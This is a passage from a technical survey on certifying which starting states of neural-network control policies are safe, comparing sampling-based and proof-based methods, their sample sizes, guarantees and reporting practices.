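Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent little more than doubles the required sample, while guaranteeing a tenfold smaller unsafe share takes ten times as many starts. The main attraction of sampling is that the required sample doesn't depend on the number of variables or the size of the network. Conformal methods for unknown environments use a similar counting argument.

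The calculation is valid only if we fix the sample size in advance and every start passes. If one of the 299 fails, we can't draw another 299 and report only the second batch. A test that allows one failure needs 473 starts to support the same conclusion.

### When each run is random

A single run can only show whether a starting state is safe if that state always leads to the same outcome. If faults occur at random, one run can't show whether the probability of failure from that state is below the threshold.

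We therefore need a second layer of sampling, with many runs from each sampled start. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, and we want 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of starts exceed it. One simple way is to allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error in each layer:

- For the outer layer, 368 sampled starts are enough.
- For the inner layer, each start may pass wrongly with probability at most 0.025/368, which takes 955 runs without a failure.

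The total is about 351,000 runs instead of 299. Even that is optimistic, because a start with a failure probability of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold, has only a 38 per cent chance of producing 955 runs without a failure. A practical test would have to tolerate a few failures and use more runs.

In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) combine the two layers more efficiently. They study policies that must work in varying conditions, such as one that flies a drone in different winds each day. They sample environments and estimate the policy's performance in each one from runs. They assume that a few of these inner estimates are wrong and count those samples as failures, rather than requiring every estimate to be right. Their theorem needs only independent samples and a bound for each that holds with a known confidence, so it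 would also apply to sampled starting states.

In five of their six benchmarks, Schnitzer and colleagues tested the policy in 300 environments, using up to a million runs in each. They guarantee with 99 per cent confidence that performance falls below the stated level in at most 2.7 per cent of new environments. If they had known the exact performance in each of the 300, the limit would have been 1.5 per cent, so estimating performance from runs raised the limit by 1.2 percentage points. The measured share of environments below the stated level was 0.5 per cent or less.

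A design that draws a new start for every run needs far fewer runs. If 459 such runs all end safely, the failure probability averaged over starts is at most 1 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. If a share u of starts each failed with probability p or more, this average would be at least u × p. An average of at most 1 per cent therefore means that no more than a tenth of starts can have a failure probability of 0.1 or more, but every start could still have a failure probability of 0.01.

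### Sampling box by box

None of these tests shows where the unsafe starts are. The method that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues propose, called ε-ProVe, finds out by testing one box at a time. It takes a network and a condition on its output, such as never choosing "forward" in front of an obstacle. Like MOSAIC, it adds a layer to the network, here with an output that is zero or more exactly when the condition holds. Then, starting with a box that contains all the inputs of interest, it does the following:

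1. Draw n random points from the box and run the network on each.
2. If every point meets the condition, accept the box as safe.
3. If every point violates it, reject the box as unsafe.
4. If the results are mixed, split the box in two and test both halves.

It stops when no boxes remain or when the remaining boxes reach a minimum size, which is the ε in the name. It leaves any boxes that are still undecided out of the safe region.

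This saves work in the earlier example of starts on the line from 0 to 3, with a horizon of one step and a threshold of 0.18, using the recursion to check whether each sampled start is safe. After five rounds of halving, ε-ProVe will almost certainly have accepted the starts from 1.03125 to 3, the same region that MOSAIC certifies. But it has only one box left to split, while MOSAIC has eleven. Once every sample from the box between 0 and 0.75 is found to be unsafe, ε-ProVe rejects that box and never returns to it.

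The choice of cut matters in larger problems. The best rule that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues tried looks for the cut that best separates safe samples from unsafe ones. For one aircraft network, this rule produced 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds, while picking the variable to cut at random produced more than 22,000 and took over four minutes.

### How many samples each box needs

If the safe share of a box is below R, all n samples from it are safe with probability less than Rⁿ. A single test therefore avoids this mistake with probability at least 1 − Rⁿ, and m independent tests all avoid it with probability at least (1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ. For an overall confidence of α, this must be at least α. Solving for n gives

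n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R.

With R = 0.995, α = 0.999 and m = 1,000 boxes, each box needs about 2,760 samples. A single box would need 1,379 samples, and 10,000 boxes would need 3,216 each. Every tenfold increase in the number of boxes adds only about 460 samples per box.

In the paper's theorem, m must be at least the number of accepted boxes and at least the number of rejected ones. Strictly, it should count every box tested, because a box that the method splits could also have passed by luck. This makes little difference in practice, since the experiments used 3,500 samples per box, enough for about 41,600 tests at the stated confidence.

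### What an accepted box may contain

With 99.9 per cent confidence, at least 99.5 per cent of the volume of every accepted box meets the condition. The remaining volume, up to 0.5 per cent, can be anywhere in the box, including where the agent usually starts. Sampling will often miss small violations. With 2,757 samples, a box in which 0.1 per cent of the volume is unsafe passes 6 per cent of the time, and one with 0.01 per cent unsafe passes 76 per cent of the time.

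In high dimensions, half a per cent of the volume can also extend over most of the range of every variable. A smaller box with this volume and the same proportions as the original has sides 7 per cent as long in two dimensions and 79 per cent as long in 22. Whether it is acceptable that this much of the volume could contain violations depends on how the agent's starting states arise.

The measured errors were much smaller than the guarantee allows. For one network with two inputs, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues checked all 252 accepted boxes with an exact method. They found violations in only two, covering at most 0.049 per cent of either box. For another network of the same size, the accepted boxes covered 78.5 per cent of the inputs, while the exact safe share was 79.1 per cent. Sampling took 0.4 seconds, and the exact count took almost four hours.

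No exact count was available for a robot controller with 22 inputs. After a minute, the accepted boxes covered 64.7 per cent of its input space. Sampling a million random points took only 0.6 seconds and gave an estimate of 67.6 per cent for the safe share, but it doesn't show which parts of the space are safe.

### From single actions to whole runs

ε-ProVe runs the network once for each sample, so it checks single actions, not whole runs. In an accepted box, the policy's next action is almost always acceptable, but the agent may still fail later. On the line, every outer start passes a test of this sort, yet fails within three steps with probability 0.192.

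The method can be extended to runs by replacing the network's output with the result of a simulation. The sampling argument still holds because it does not depend on what produces the yes-or-no answer. The simulator must be able to start from any state, and its model must be correct. If the runs are deterministic, each sample takes one simulation of k steps instead of one evaluation of the network.

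Sampling requires far more runs when faults are random. A thousand boxes with 2,757 samples each contain about 2.8 million starts. Comparing each start with a threshold of 0.01, while keeping the total chance of an inner error to 0.001, would take 2,163 runs without a failure per start, or about six billion runs in total.

For sticky actions and a short horizon, computing each start's exact failure probability by following every possible run takes less computation than sampling. Each start has at most 128 possible runs over seven steps. The exact calculation removes the inner layer of sampling and reduces the total to about 350 million runs. At 20 steps, each start has more than a million possible runs, and sampling again takes less computation.

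### Proved and sampled maps compared

*PREMAP* (2024) addresses the same single-action problem as ε-ProVe but proves that every point in its regions meets the condition. Like MOSAIC, it encloses each ReLU between straight lines. This gives a linear inequality for each piece of the input space, and any point in the piece that satisfies the inequality is certain to meet the condition. If the certified part is too small, the program splits the piece and tries again. PREMAP uses random samples to tighten the inequalities and to estimate how much of the true region it has found (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*). An unlucky sample can make the region smaller or the estimate wrong, but it can't add a point that fails the condition.

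Marzari, Bicego and colleagues introduced RF-ProVe in 2025 to produce fewer boxes than ε-ProVe. It trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 labelled samples. Each tree cuts the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps those in which every sample meets the condition. It then draws new samples from each remaining box and discards the box if any fail.

This second test is needed because a tree picks boxes whose samples happen to look clean. In an aircraft task called Dubin's rejoin, the test reduced the share of the reported region that was wrong from 3.4 per cent to 0.3 per cent. RF-ProVe skips the test when a box already contains enough training samples, which weakens the guarantee for that box.

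RF-ProVe calculates its sample size as ln δ / ln R, which is the number needed to test a single box. With δ = 0.001, each test has 99.9 per cent confidence, but the chance that 136 independent tests are all correct is only guaranteed to be at least about 87 per cent.

Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey reproduces a comparison of these methods from the RF-ProVe paper. The table shows three of the comparison's four tasks, with region counts from that paper. VCAS is a system that prevents aircraft collisions by telling pilots to climb or descend. "Error" is the share of the reported region that does not belong in it.

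| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Regions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0 | 131 | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0 | 15 | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 122 | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 | 0.3 |
| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0 | 66 | 32.4 |
| Cart-pole | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.27% | 72 | 2 |
| Cart-pole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 22 | 4.5 |
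| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0 | 1,002 | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 4,929 | 260 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 136 | 66 |

The survey describes coverage as the share of the *unsafe* set that each method found. Missing some states only makes an estimate of the safe set more conservative, but a method that maps 90 per cent of the unsafe set leaves a tenth of the unsafe states unmarked, so the unmarked area isn't a safe region. To obtain one, the method has to map the opposite condition. In the original experiments, the condition was that the network's output favoured a particular action, such as pushing the cart to the left, which isn't unsafe in itself.

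The speeds in the table support accepting a small error, most clearly on Dubin's rejoin, where only RF-ProVe reached the target of 90 per cent coverage. PREMAP stopped at 78.7 per cent after almost eleven minutes, and ε-ProVe had memory problems.

On easier tasks, newer sound methods have closed much of the gap. Björklund and colleagues improved PREMAP with better splitting rules and tighter bounds. Their version covered 96.4 per cent of the VCAS region in 0.8 seconds, with no wrong points, but only 46.5 per cent on Dubin's rejoin in ten minutes. The hardware and some of the input ranges differ from those in the table, so small differences in time mean little. Still, there is now hardly any reason to accept even a small error on a problem like VCAS.

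### Fitting a region to sampled runs

Other methods sample whole runs. They usually choose a simple shape for the region instead of collecting boxes, and adjust it until the runs support it.

*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) begins with a learned function that should be positive at safe starting states but may be wrong. The method samples starting states that the function marks as safe and simulates the policy from each one. If any fail, it raises the cut-off above their values, which shrinks the region, and draws new samples until every state in a sample passes.

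For a simple steered vehicle, the paper uses 75,683 samples to limit the unsafe share to 0.1 per cent, with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of error. This number equals (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), where ε is the unsafe share and β the chance of error. The formula behind the 299 starts is less cautious and would need 36,823 samples.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, estimate the safe region with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. They first compute a small ellipsoid that is provably safe for a linear controller under a simplified model. Then they train a neural network policy and test it with random starts and disturbances, one run for each pair. If the policy passes, they lengthen one axis of the ellipsoid, train the policy further and test again. Any failures become training examples. When they can't find a policy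 that passes, they return to the last one that did, stop lengthening that axis and move on to the next.

The final region was 6.14 times as large as the provable one for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor drone. If these are ratios of volume, as the method's objective suggests, the axes grew by about 57 per cent on average in both cases, because the cart-pole has four variables and the drone has twelve. The regions being compared also have different controllers and guarantees. The small ellipsoid is proved safe for the linear controller, while for the large one there is 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of random runs with the network violate a constraint. Four policies trained with standard reinforcement learning methods failed the same test, with violation rates between 7 and 54 per cent in the enlarged regions.

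The stated confidence applies to one test, but this procedure repeats the test with new policies and larger regions. If 20 unsafe candidates each have a 1 per cent chance of passing, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one passes. A final test with fresh runs after training has ended would avoid this problem, as long as a failure did not lead to another attempt.

### An inner and an outer region

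In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) fit two regions to the same runs, one cautious and one generous. They first train a variational autoencoder because their agents take images as input. This network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the border of each region is a linear function of these numbers.

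They then collect N runs and label each one safe or unsafe. The cautious region starts from the agent's usual starting states and grows through states from safe runs, as long as the states that follow also belong to it. The generous region starts as almost the whole space and shrinks. States in the generous region but not in the cautious one are "tentatively unsafe", and the agent receives extra training on runs that pass through them.

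The statistical part extends the basic calculation to regions that the same sample helped to choose. Let d be the number of adjustable values in the border, and let k be the number of runs that break the condition and are set aside. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the violation probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

C(k + d − 1, k) × the sum of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i) for i from 0 to k + d − 1 is at most δ.

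With k = 0 and d = 1, this reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, the formula that gives the 299 starts. Larger values of k and d raise the limit, because a border with more adjustable values can fit the sample by chance.

To calculate their results, Prashant and Easwaran replace this condition with a simpler formula:

ε ≥ (1/N) × (k + d − 1 + √(2(k + d − 1) ln(1/δ))).

This formula can give limits that are too low. With k = 0 and d = 1, it gives a limit of zero, although a finite number of safe runs cannot rule out every failure. With 1,000 runs, δ = 0.001, k = 100 and d = 11, it gives 0.15, while the original condition requires about 0.21. The published bounds may therefore be too optimistic.

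Those bounds use 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001. Prashant and Easwaran interpret the limits for the two regions as a lower and an upper bound on the policy's probability of violating the safety constraints. "Ant" is a simulated four-legged robot.

| Training | Ant | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| Then more ordinary training | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| Then training against deliberate disturbances | 9% to 24% | 10% to 19% |
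| Then training between the two regions | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |

The narrowest ranges are for the retrained policies, so they don't make the map of the original policy more precise. The table also doesn't give the size of either region. Regions would be unnecessary if only the average violation probability mattered, because counting the failures in 1,000 runs determines it to within about 6 percentage points at the same confidence.

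The method also assumes that every starting state in the agent's usual range is safe. It therefore maps the states the agent reaches from those starts, and can't identify which of the starts are unsafe. Working from images is also difficult because a single image of a pole shows its angle but not its speed. Unless the input combines several frames, an upright pole at rest and one falling quickly through the same position get the same label.

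## Which starting states a guarantee covers and how to report it

Box methods and certificates bound the failure probability from every state in a certified region. Sampling bounds it from most states in the region but doesn't show which ones are the exceptions. Whether the sampling bound is good enough depends on how the agent's starting state is determined.

### The case for covering every state

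Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a region is unsafe and that the agent always fails when it starts there. If every start in the region is equally likely, one run in a thousand fails. But if the unsafe part surrounds a charging station where the agent begins 30 per cent of its runs, three runs in ten fail. If an adversary can choose the start, every run fails.

A guarantee for every state in the region means that F(s, k) is below p from every start, so the average of F(s, k) is also below p, however the starts are distributed within the region.

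A guarantee that covers most states in a region weakens when the distribution of starting states changes. If no part of the region becomes more than r times as likely as it was during sampling, the unsafe share grows by a factor of at most r. With r = 10, a 1 per cent limit on the unsafe share becomes 10 per cent, and an adversary who chooses the starting states can make r as large as they like.

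*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) shows that testing can miss counterexamples that verification finds. A neural network that controls a car in traffic had no crashes in an evaluation from 1,000 starting conditions, but verification then found 11,059 regions containing counterexamples in 1.9 hours. The two results are compatible, because 1,000 random runs without a crash only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average crash probability is below 0.3 per cent. The counterexamples rule out a claim that the network meets its safety condition everywhere, but the number of regions doesn't show how large they are or how often the car would enter one.

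### The case for covering most states

For a large system, a guarantee for most states may be the only one available. Ma and colleagues compared their method for camera-based controllers with an earlier one that verifies a controller over its whole input space. On a drone with 64 × 64-pixel images (4,096 inputs), the earlier method failed entirely because verification required too much computation.

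Requiring safety in the worst case can also rule out systems that are safe enough. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out that a certificate that must hold under every possible disturbance can be overly conservative or may not exist.

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems, but warns that they may miss rare events and rely on input assumptions that may not hold in practice. This is a serious problem if the starting states can change without anyone noticing. It matters much less for a machine that starts thousands of times under stable conditions, because its operators can sample the actual starting states and keep checking them.

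### Confidence in one state and in all of them

Some statistical guarantees contain the words "for every state" and still allow exceptions. Wu, Wagner and colleagues study systems with known dynamics and an unknown disturbance distribution. They fit a certificate to a random sample of disturbances and distinguish two kinds of result:

- *State-pointwise*: for every state, there is confidence 1 − δ that the bound holds at that state.
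- *State-uniform*: there is confidence 1 − δ that the bound holds at every state at once.

In practice, a pointwise result guarantees the bound for most states. With δ = 0.01, it allows the bound to be wrong at 1 per cent of states for every possible sample, as long as the wrong states differ from one sample to the next. The bound is then wrong at each state for only 1 per cent of samples, but no sample gives a certificate that is right everywhere.

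The difference between pointwise and uniform results matters for longer runs. Wu and colleagues note that their pointwise result for one step doesn't directly extend to several, because a run passes through many states and the bound may be wrong at any of them. The uniform result does extend, so if it limits the chance of leaving the region to ε = 0.03 per step, the agent stays there for seven steps with probability at least 0.97⁷, or about 0.81.

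The uniform guarantee is stronger than the pointwise one but can require fewer sampled disturbances. For a certificate with 15 coefficients, ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001, the paper's formulas give 1,461 samples for the uniform guarantee and about 19,400 for the pointwise one. The uniform theorem needs fewer because it applies only to certificates that are linear in their coefficients.

### Every appearance, most starting states

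When a vehicle steers by camera, its safety depends on where it starts and on what the scene looks like. Engineers can often collect a sample of realistic starting states, but it is much harder to estimate the probability of each combination of lighting, road texture and background. Ma and colleagues therefore propose *semi-probabilistic verification*, which is statistical over starting states and worst-case over appearances.

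To reason about appearances, they train a second neural network, the generator, to produce camera images. Its inputs are the vehicle's state and a short list of numbers z, which represents everything else that affects the image. They assume that for every state and every real environment, some z produces an image within a fixed distance of the real one. For each sampled start, the method then works as follows:

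1. Take all the images within that distance of anything the generator can produce in the current state.
2. Bound the actions that the controller could choose for those images.
3. Compute a set that contains every state to which those actions could lead.
4. Repeat from that whole set until the horizon ends, and accept the start if the vehicle cannot reach an unsafe state.

The proof that this covers the real vehicle is by induction. Suppose the vehicle's real state lies in the computed set at some step. By the assumption, the real image is among those considered, so the real action is too, and the next real state lies in the next computed set. The argument holds even if the appearance changes from one step to the next.

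The statistical part is the formula from the first section, which subtracts a margin from the share of sampled starts that pass. The experiments used 2,000 starts and 95 per cent confidence, so the margin is 0.03 and the formula can certify at most 97 per cent of starts, even if every sampled start passes. The calculation used for the 299 safe starts in the previous section would certify 99.85 per cent if all 2,000 passed.

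Ma and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

| Task | Images for training the generator | Image size in pixels | Condition for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft, simulated | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | within 12.5 m of the centreline |
| Car in a lane, simulated | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | within 1 m of the lane's centre |
| Small real car in a model city | 400, added to the simulated ones | 8 × 16 | within 1 m of the lane's centre |
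| Drone avoiding an obstacle, simulated | 20,000 | 64 × 64 | altitude from 0.2 to 15 m, limited tilt |

They also included bounds on the reachable states in the training loss, so that the controllers would pass this verification. The guaranteed share of safe starting states was higher for these controllers than for those from three earlier training methods.

The assumption about the generator is the weakest part. Ma and colleagues tested it by searching for the z that best reproduced each test image, and found that the average error fell quickly as z became longer. This supports the assumption but cannot establish it, because the assumption concerns the worst image, not the average. For the taxiing aircraft, the training images also covered only positions up to 10 metres from the centreline, although a run counts as safe up to 12.5 metres. Between those distances, the guarantee relies on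 the generator working outside its training data.

The result is also a single percentage, which doesn't show where the safe starting states are. Each proof covers one exact starting state, and even 2,000 such points have zero total volume. Repeating the test separately in each box could show where the safe starting states are.

Taking the worst case over how the scene looks avoids a misleading average. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, studied another taxiing aircraft, whose network estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images and 54 per cent of dark ones. With most starts on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the worst-case failure probability over 40 steps was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. Pooling the images gave 0.307, which is far too high for bright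 light and far too low for the dark.

### From a map to an overall risk

If we know how often the agent starts in each region, we can use a map of failure bounds to bound the overall probability that a run fails. We multiply each region's bound by the probability of starting there and add the results. The sum is an upper bound because a run that starts in a region fails with probability at most that region's bound.

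Suppose a map has three regions, with bounds of 0, 0.1 and 1:

| Failure bound | Share of volume | Risk added if starts are uniform | Share of actual starts | Risk added by actual starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 | 30% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Total | 100% | 0.12 | 100% | 0.43 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the certified region covers 90 per cent of the volume but only 60 per cent of the actual starts. The overall bound is more than three times as high as the bound calculated for uniformly distributed starts. Volume alone is therefore a poor guide to how the agent will do in use.

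The 0.43 could also be a large overestimate, because a bound of 1 may only mean that the method couldn't analyse the region. If the real failure probability there were 0.05, the overall risk would be at most 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. Further splitting should start in this region, because it contributes 93 per cent of the 0.43.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to check single decisions of a network whose inputs follow a bell curve. The method always splits the undecided box with the highest probability. The total probability of the boxes proved safe is a lower bound on the chance of a safe decision, and 1 minus the total probability of the boxes proved unsafe is an upper bound. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, the method showed in 47 seconds that this chance is between 98.5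 and 100 per cent. A method that always halved a box's longest side had not finished after two hours.

For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, however, the undecided boxes still accounted for between 8 and 65 per cent of the probability. The program had stopped splitting any box with a probability below 0.001, so the 65 per cent consisted of at least 650 boxes. Although each box was negligible, together they left the result very uncertain.

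### When the distribution of starts is uncertain

Engineers often know something about where an agent will start, but not the exact distribution of starting states. Watson and colleagues express this as limits on the distribution, for example that at least 90 per cent of starts are near the centreline. They then use a linear program to find the riskiest distribution within those limits.

In the three-region example, suppose we know only that at most 20 per cent of starts fall in the worst region. The riskiest distribution puts 20 per cent there and the other 80 per cent in the middle region, which gives a bound of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

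The same calculation can also start from an acceptable risk and find which distributions of starting states meet it. For an overall limit of 0.05, the share of starts in the worst region plus a tenth of the share in the middle region must not exceed 0.05. If 30 per cent of starts fall in the middle region, at most 2 per cent may fall in the worst one.

Watson and colleagues applied the forward calculation to the taxiing aircraft and to a simulated race car. The table gives the highest failure probability under each limit.

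| At least 90% of starts are | Aircraft in bright light | Race car, four left turns |
|---|---|---|
| Centred and pointing straight ahead | 0.030 | 0.338 |
| Near the centre | 0.099 | 0.586 |
| On the far right | 0.215 | 0.804 |

The rows differ only in the limits on the starting states. For the aircraft, moving most starts from the centre to the far right raises the risk sevenfold.

### What a report has to state

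Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery and found that many safety guarantees hold only from a declared set of starting states. They recommend that researchers state this dependence, describe the set's shape and size, and test how changing the set affects the guarantee. On the line from the first section, with a horizon of two steps and a threshold of 0.18, the safe region begins 1 unit from the centre. Extending it inwards to 0.9 would raise the worst failure probability from 0.16 to 0.2, which is above the threshold, so there is no margin at that edge.

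The survey also proposes writing statistical guarantees as two nested probabilities, one for the data sample and one for the runs. For a safe region, the report must also state which quantity from the first section the guarantee limits: the failure probability of every start, the share of unsafe starts, or the average failure probability. These limits are not interchangeable. If at most a share ε of starts have a failure probability of p or more, the average is only known to be below p + ε, because those starts may fail every time. If both p and ε are 1 per cent, the average could be almost 2 per cent.

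The table shows two complete reports for the line. The first comes from a proof, and the second from 299 random starts, with the exact failure probability computed for each.

| Item | Proved | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Each action moves the point by exactly 2 | Same |
| Faults | Each action executes twice with probability 0.2, independently of earlier faults | Same |
| Sensor noise | None | None |
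| Failure | A step ends more than 3 from the centre | Same |
| Horizon | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| Threshold | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Region | From 1 to 3 on either side of the centre | Same |
| Guarantee | Every state | At least 99% of states |
| Confidence | Not needed | 95% |
| Distribution behind the percentage | Not needed | Uniform over the region |

Leaving out a line can make the report useless. The first section showed this for the horizon, and the threshold matters just as much, since at a threshold of 0.15 only four isolated points are safe. Without the last line, a reader cannot tell whether the 99 per cent refers to the volume of the region or to the places where the agent starts.

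### What the plots hide

Plots can hide some of this information even when the analysis behind them is sound. A heatmap like Bacci and Parker's gives equal areas equal prominence, however often the agent starts in them. Its colours also don't distinguish a dangerous box from one with a loose bound. If the state has more than two variables, the map must fix the variables it doesn't plot or show the worst case over them, and the caption needs to specify which.

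A histogram of volume against failure bound doesn't show where the regions are. In the three-region example, its bars would be 70, 20 and 10 per cent whether the overall bound was 0.12 or 0.43. Setting each bar's height to the probability of starting in that region would solve this, but the histogram would then apply to only one distribution of starts.

Projecting many variables onto two axes can put distant boxes in the same place, so a large safe box may hide a small dangerous one. Publishing the full list of boxes and their bounds avoids all these problems, because users can calculate the risk for their own starting states.

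### Evidence for choosing a guarantee

The most useful evidence is a record of where the agent starts in practice, collected over long enough to show how much the starts vary. Suppose an operator accepts an overall failure probability of 0.02 and the threshold for a safe start is 0.01, which leaves 0.01 for unsafe starts. If no part of the region becomes more than ten times as likely as it was during sampling, the sampled guarantee must limit the unsafe share to 0.1 per cent. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes 2,995 sampled starts, all of which must pass.

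Records contain too few starts in each very small area to establish that factor of ten there. If the agent always begins at the same charging station, testing that spot directly makes more sense. If an adversary can choose the start, or the agent will be sent to places that nobody has sampled, there is no reliable limit on the shift. The operator then needs a guarantee that holds for every state in its region, even if that region is smaller.

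## How far the certified region falls short of the true one

A certified region can be small because the agent is dangerous or because the method is imprecise, and its size alone doesn't show which. A starting state outside the region may be unsafe under every policy, unsafe under this policy but not under a better one, or safe but unproven. The first case calls for avoiding the state or changing the hardware, the second for retraining the agent, and the third for computing tighter bounds.

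All three cases appear on the line from the first section if the agent has a worse policy. Suppose it moves left only if x is at least 1.5, and right otherwise. Actions still stick with probability 0.2, the horizon is two steps and the threshold is 0.18. A box method covers the starts from 0 to 3 with boxes of width 1. Leaving aside the exact border points, the failure probabilities are:

| Starts | This policy | Best possible policy | Bound from the boxes | Status |
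|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Unsafe under every policy |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | Unsafe under this policy |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 | Safe but unproven |
| 2 to 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | Certified |

From a start at 1.2, this policy moves right and immediately goes over the edge. The box from 1 to 2 contains such starts, so its bound is 1, and the method also rejects the safe starts between 1.5 and 2. Halving the boxes would certify these safe starts, and retraining could make the starts between 1 and 1.5 safe. Neither change would help with starts below 1, which are unsafe under every policy with the same actions. If the agent could also stay where it is, every start on the line would be safe.

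### The largest region any policy could achieve

Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, compute the *probabilistically safe set*, which contains every state from which some policy keeps the agent safe forever with probability at least α. Retraining the agent cannot achieve that probability from a state outside this set.

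The method finds the set by turning safety into a reward. The agent receives 1 for each step in a safe state and 0 for each step in a failure state, which it can never leave. The long-run average is therefore 1 for a run that never fails and 0 for a run that fails, however late. This means the highest expected long-run average reward from a state equals the highest probability of staying safe forever, and a linear program can compute it for all states together.

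Omidi and colleagues tested this on a pendulum, with a grid of 201 × 201 states and 81 actions. Lowering α from 1 towards 0.4 made the set almost twice as large. For an object pushed along a straight line, the set hardly grew, so relaxing the requirement enlarges the set much more in some systems than in others.

A certified region must be compared with the true region for the same horizon. On the line, a policy can keep the agent safe forever only if it starts at ±1 or ±3, but a region certified for two steps can still be correct if it covers two thirds of the line.

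The computed set is also an estimate, because Omidi and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each state and action and moved each outcome to the nearest grid point. An outcome with probability 0.01 has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 simulations. Proving that no policy can make a starting state safe requires a lower bound on the failure probability under the best policy.

### Lower bounds on failure

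The box calculation gives a lower bound if a box counts as failed only when all of it lies in the failure set, and if the calculation takes the smallest value over the sub-boxes instead of the largest. The proof mirrors the one for the upper bound. Choosing the safest available action in each sub-box makes the lower bound hold for every policy. If this bound still reaches the threshold, no policy can make any start in the box safe enough.

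Without lower bounds, we cannot tell how much of the true region the certified one leaves out. In the earlier halving example, with the original policy and a horizon of one step, five rounds certified 65.6 per cent of the starts between 0 and 3 and left eleven boxes uncertified. From the upper bounds alone, the true region could cover anything from 65.6 to 100 per cent of those starts. Lower bounds show that ten of the eleven boxes are unsafe throughout. Only the box around 1 remains undecided, so the true region covers between 65.6 and 68.8 per cent.

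Simulation can check a single start with less computation. If 300 of 1,000 runs from an uncertified start fail, its failure probability is at least 0.26 with 95 per cent confidence, so at a threshold of 0.18 the policy fails too often from that start. If only three runs fail, the bound is probably too loose to certify a start that is safe enough. Repeating this for randomly chosen uncertified starts gives an estimate of how much of the true region the method has missed.

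### Where the looseness comes from

One source of looseness is successor boxes that are too large, like those in the pendulum example.

The certified region also falls short because the model assumes the worst case separately at each step. Suppose half the starts in a box can fail only on the first step and the other half only on the second, each with probability 0.1. Every start then has a failure probability of 0.1. But if the model puts both groups in the same abstract state after the first step, it combines the worst case from each step and gets a failure probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. At a threshold of 0.15, it rejects the box even though every start in it is safe.

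Merging abstract states causes the same kind of error on a larger scale, as it did in the bouncing-ball test.

Interval MDPs can also allow probability distributions that are impossible even within a single step. *Beyond Interval MDPs* gives an example with six cells in a row and noise divided into five equally likely ranges. The first range takes the agent to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 5 or 6. The intervals limit each cell's probability separately, to at most 0.2 for the two end cells and 0.4 for the others. They therefore allow probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for the first three cells and 0 for the rest. The real system can't produce this distribution, because the fifth range always leads to cell 5 or 6.

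If failure is certain from the first three cells and impossible from the others, the interval MDP gives a failure bound of 1. The paper's alternative, a *set-valued MDP*, assigns each pair of cells its known probability of 0.2 and uses the worst cell in each pair. Only the first three pairs contain a dangerous cell, so its bound is 0.6.

The paper compares both models with simulations. The table shows the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe area, averaged over 100 randomly chosen starting cells. The unicycles are simple wheeled vehicles.

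| System | Variables | Guaranteed, interval MDP | Guaranteed, set-valued MDP | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 901 cells | 2 | 0.645 | 0.923 | over 0.99 |
| Unicycle, 37 noise ranges | 3 | 0.048 | 0.411 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| Same unicycle, 101 noise ranges | 3 | 0.479 | 0.707 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Heating for four rooms | 4 | 0.857 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

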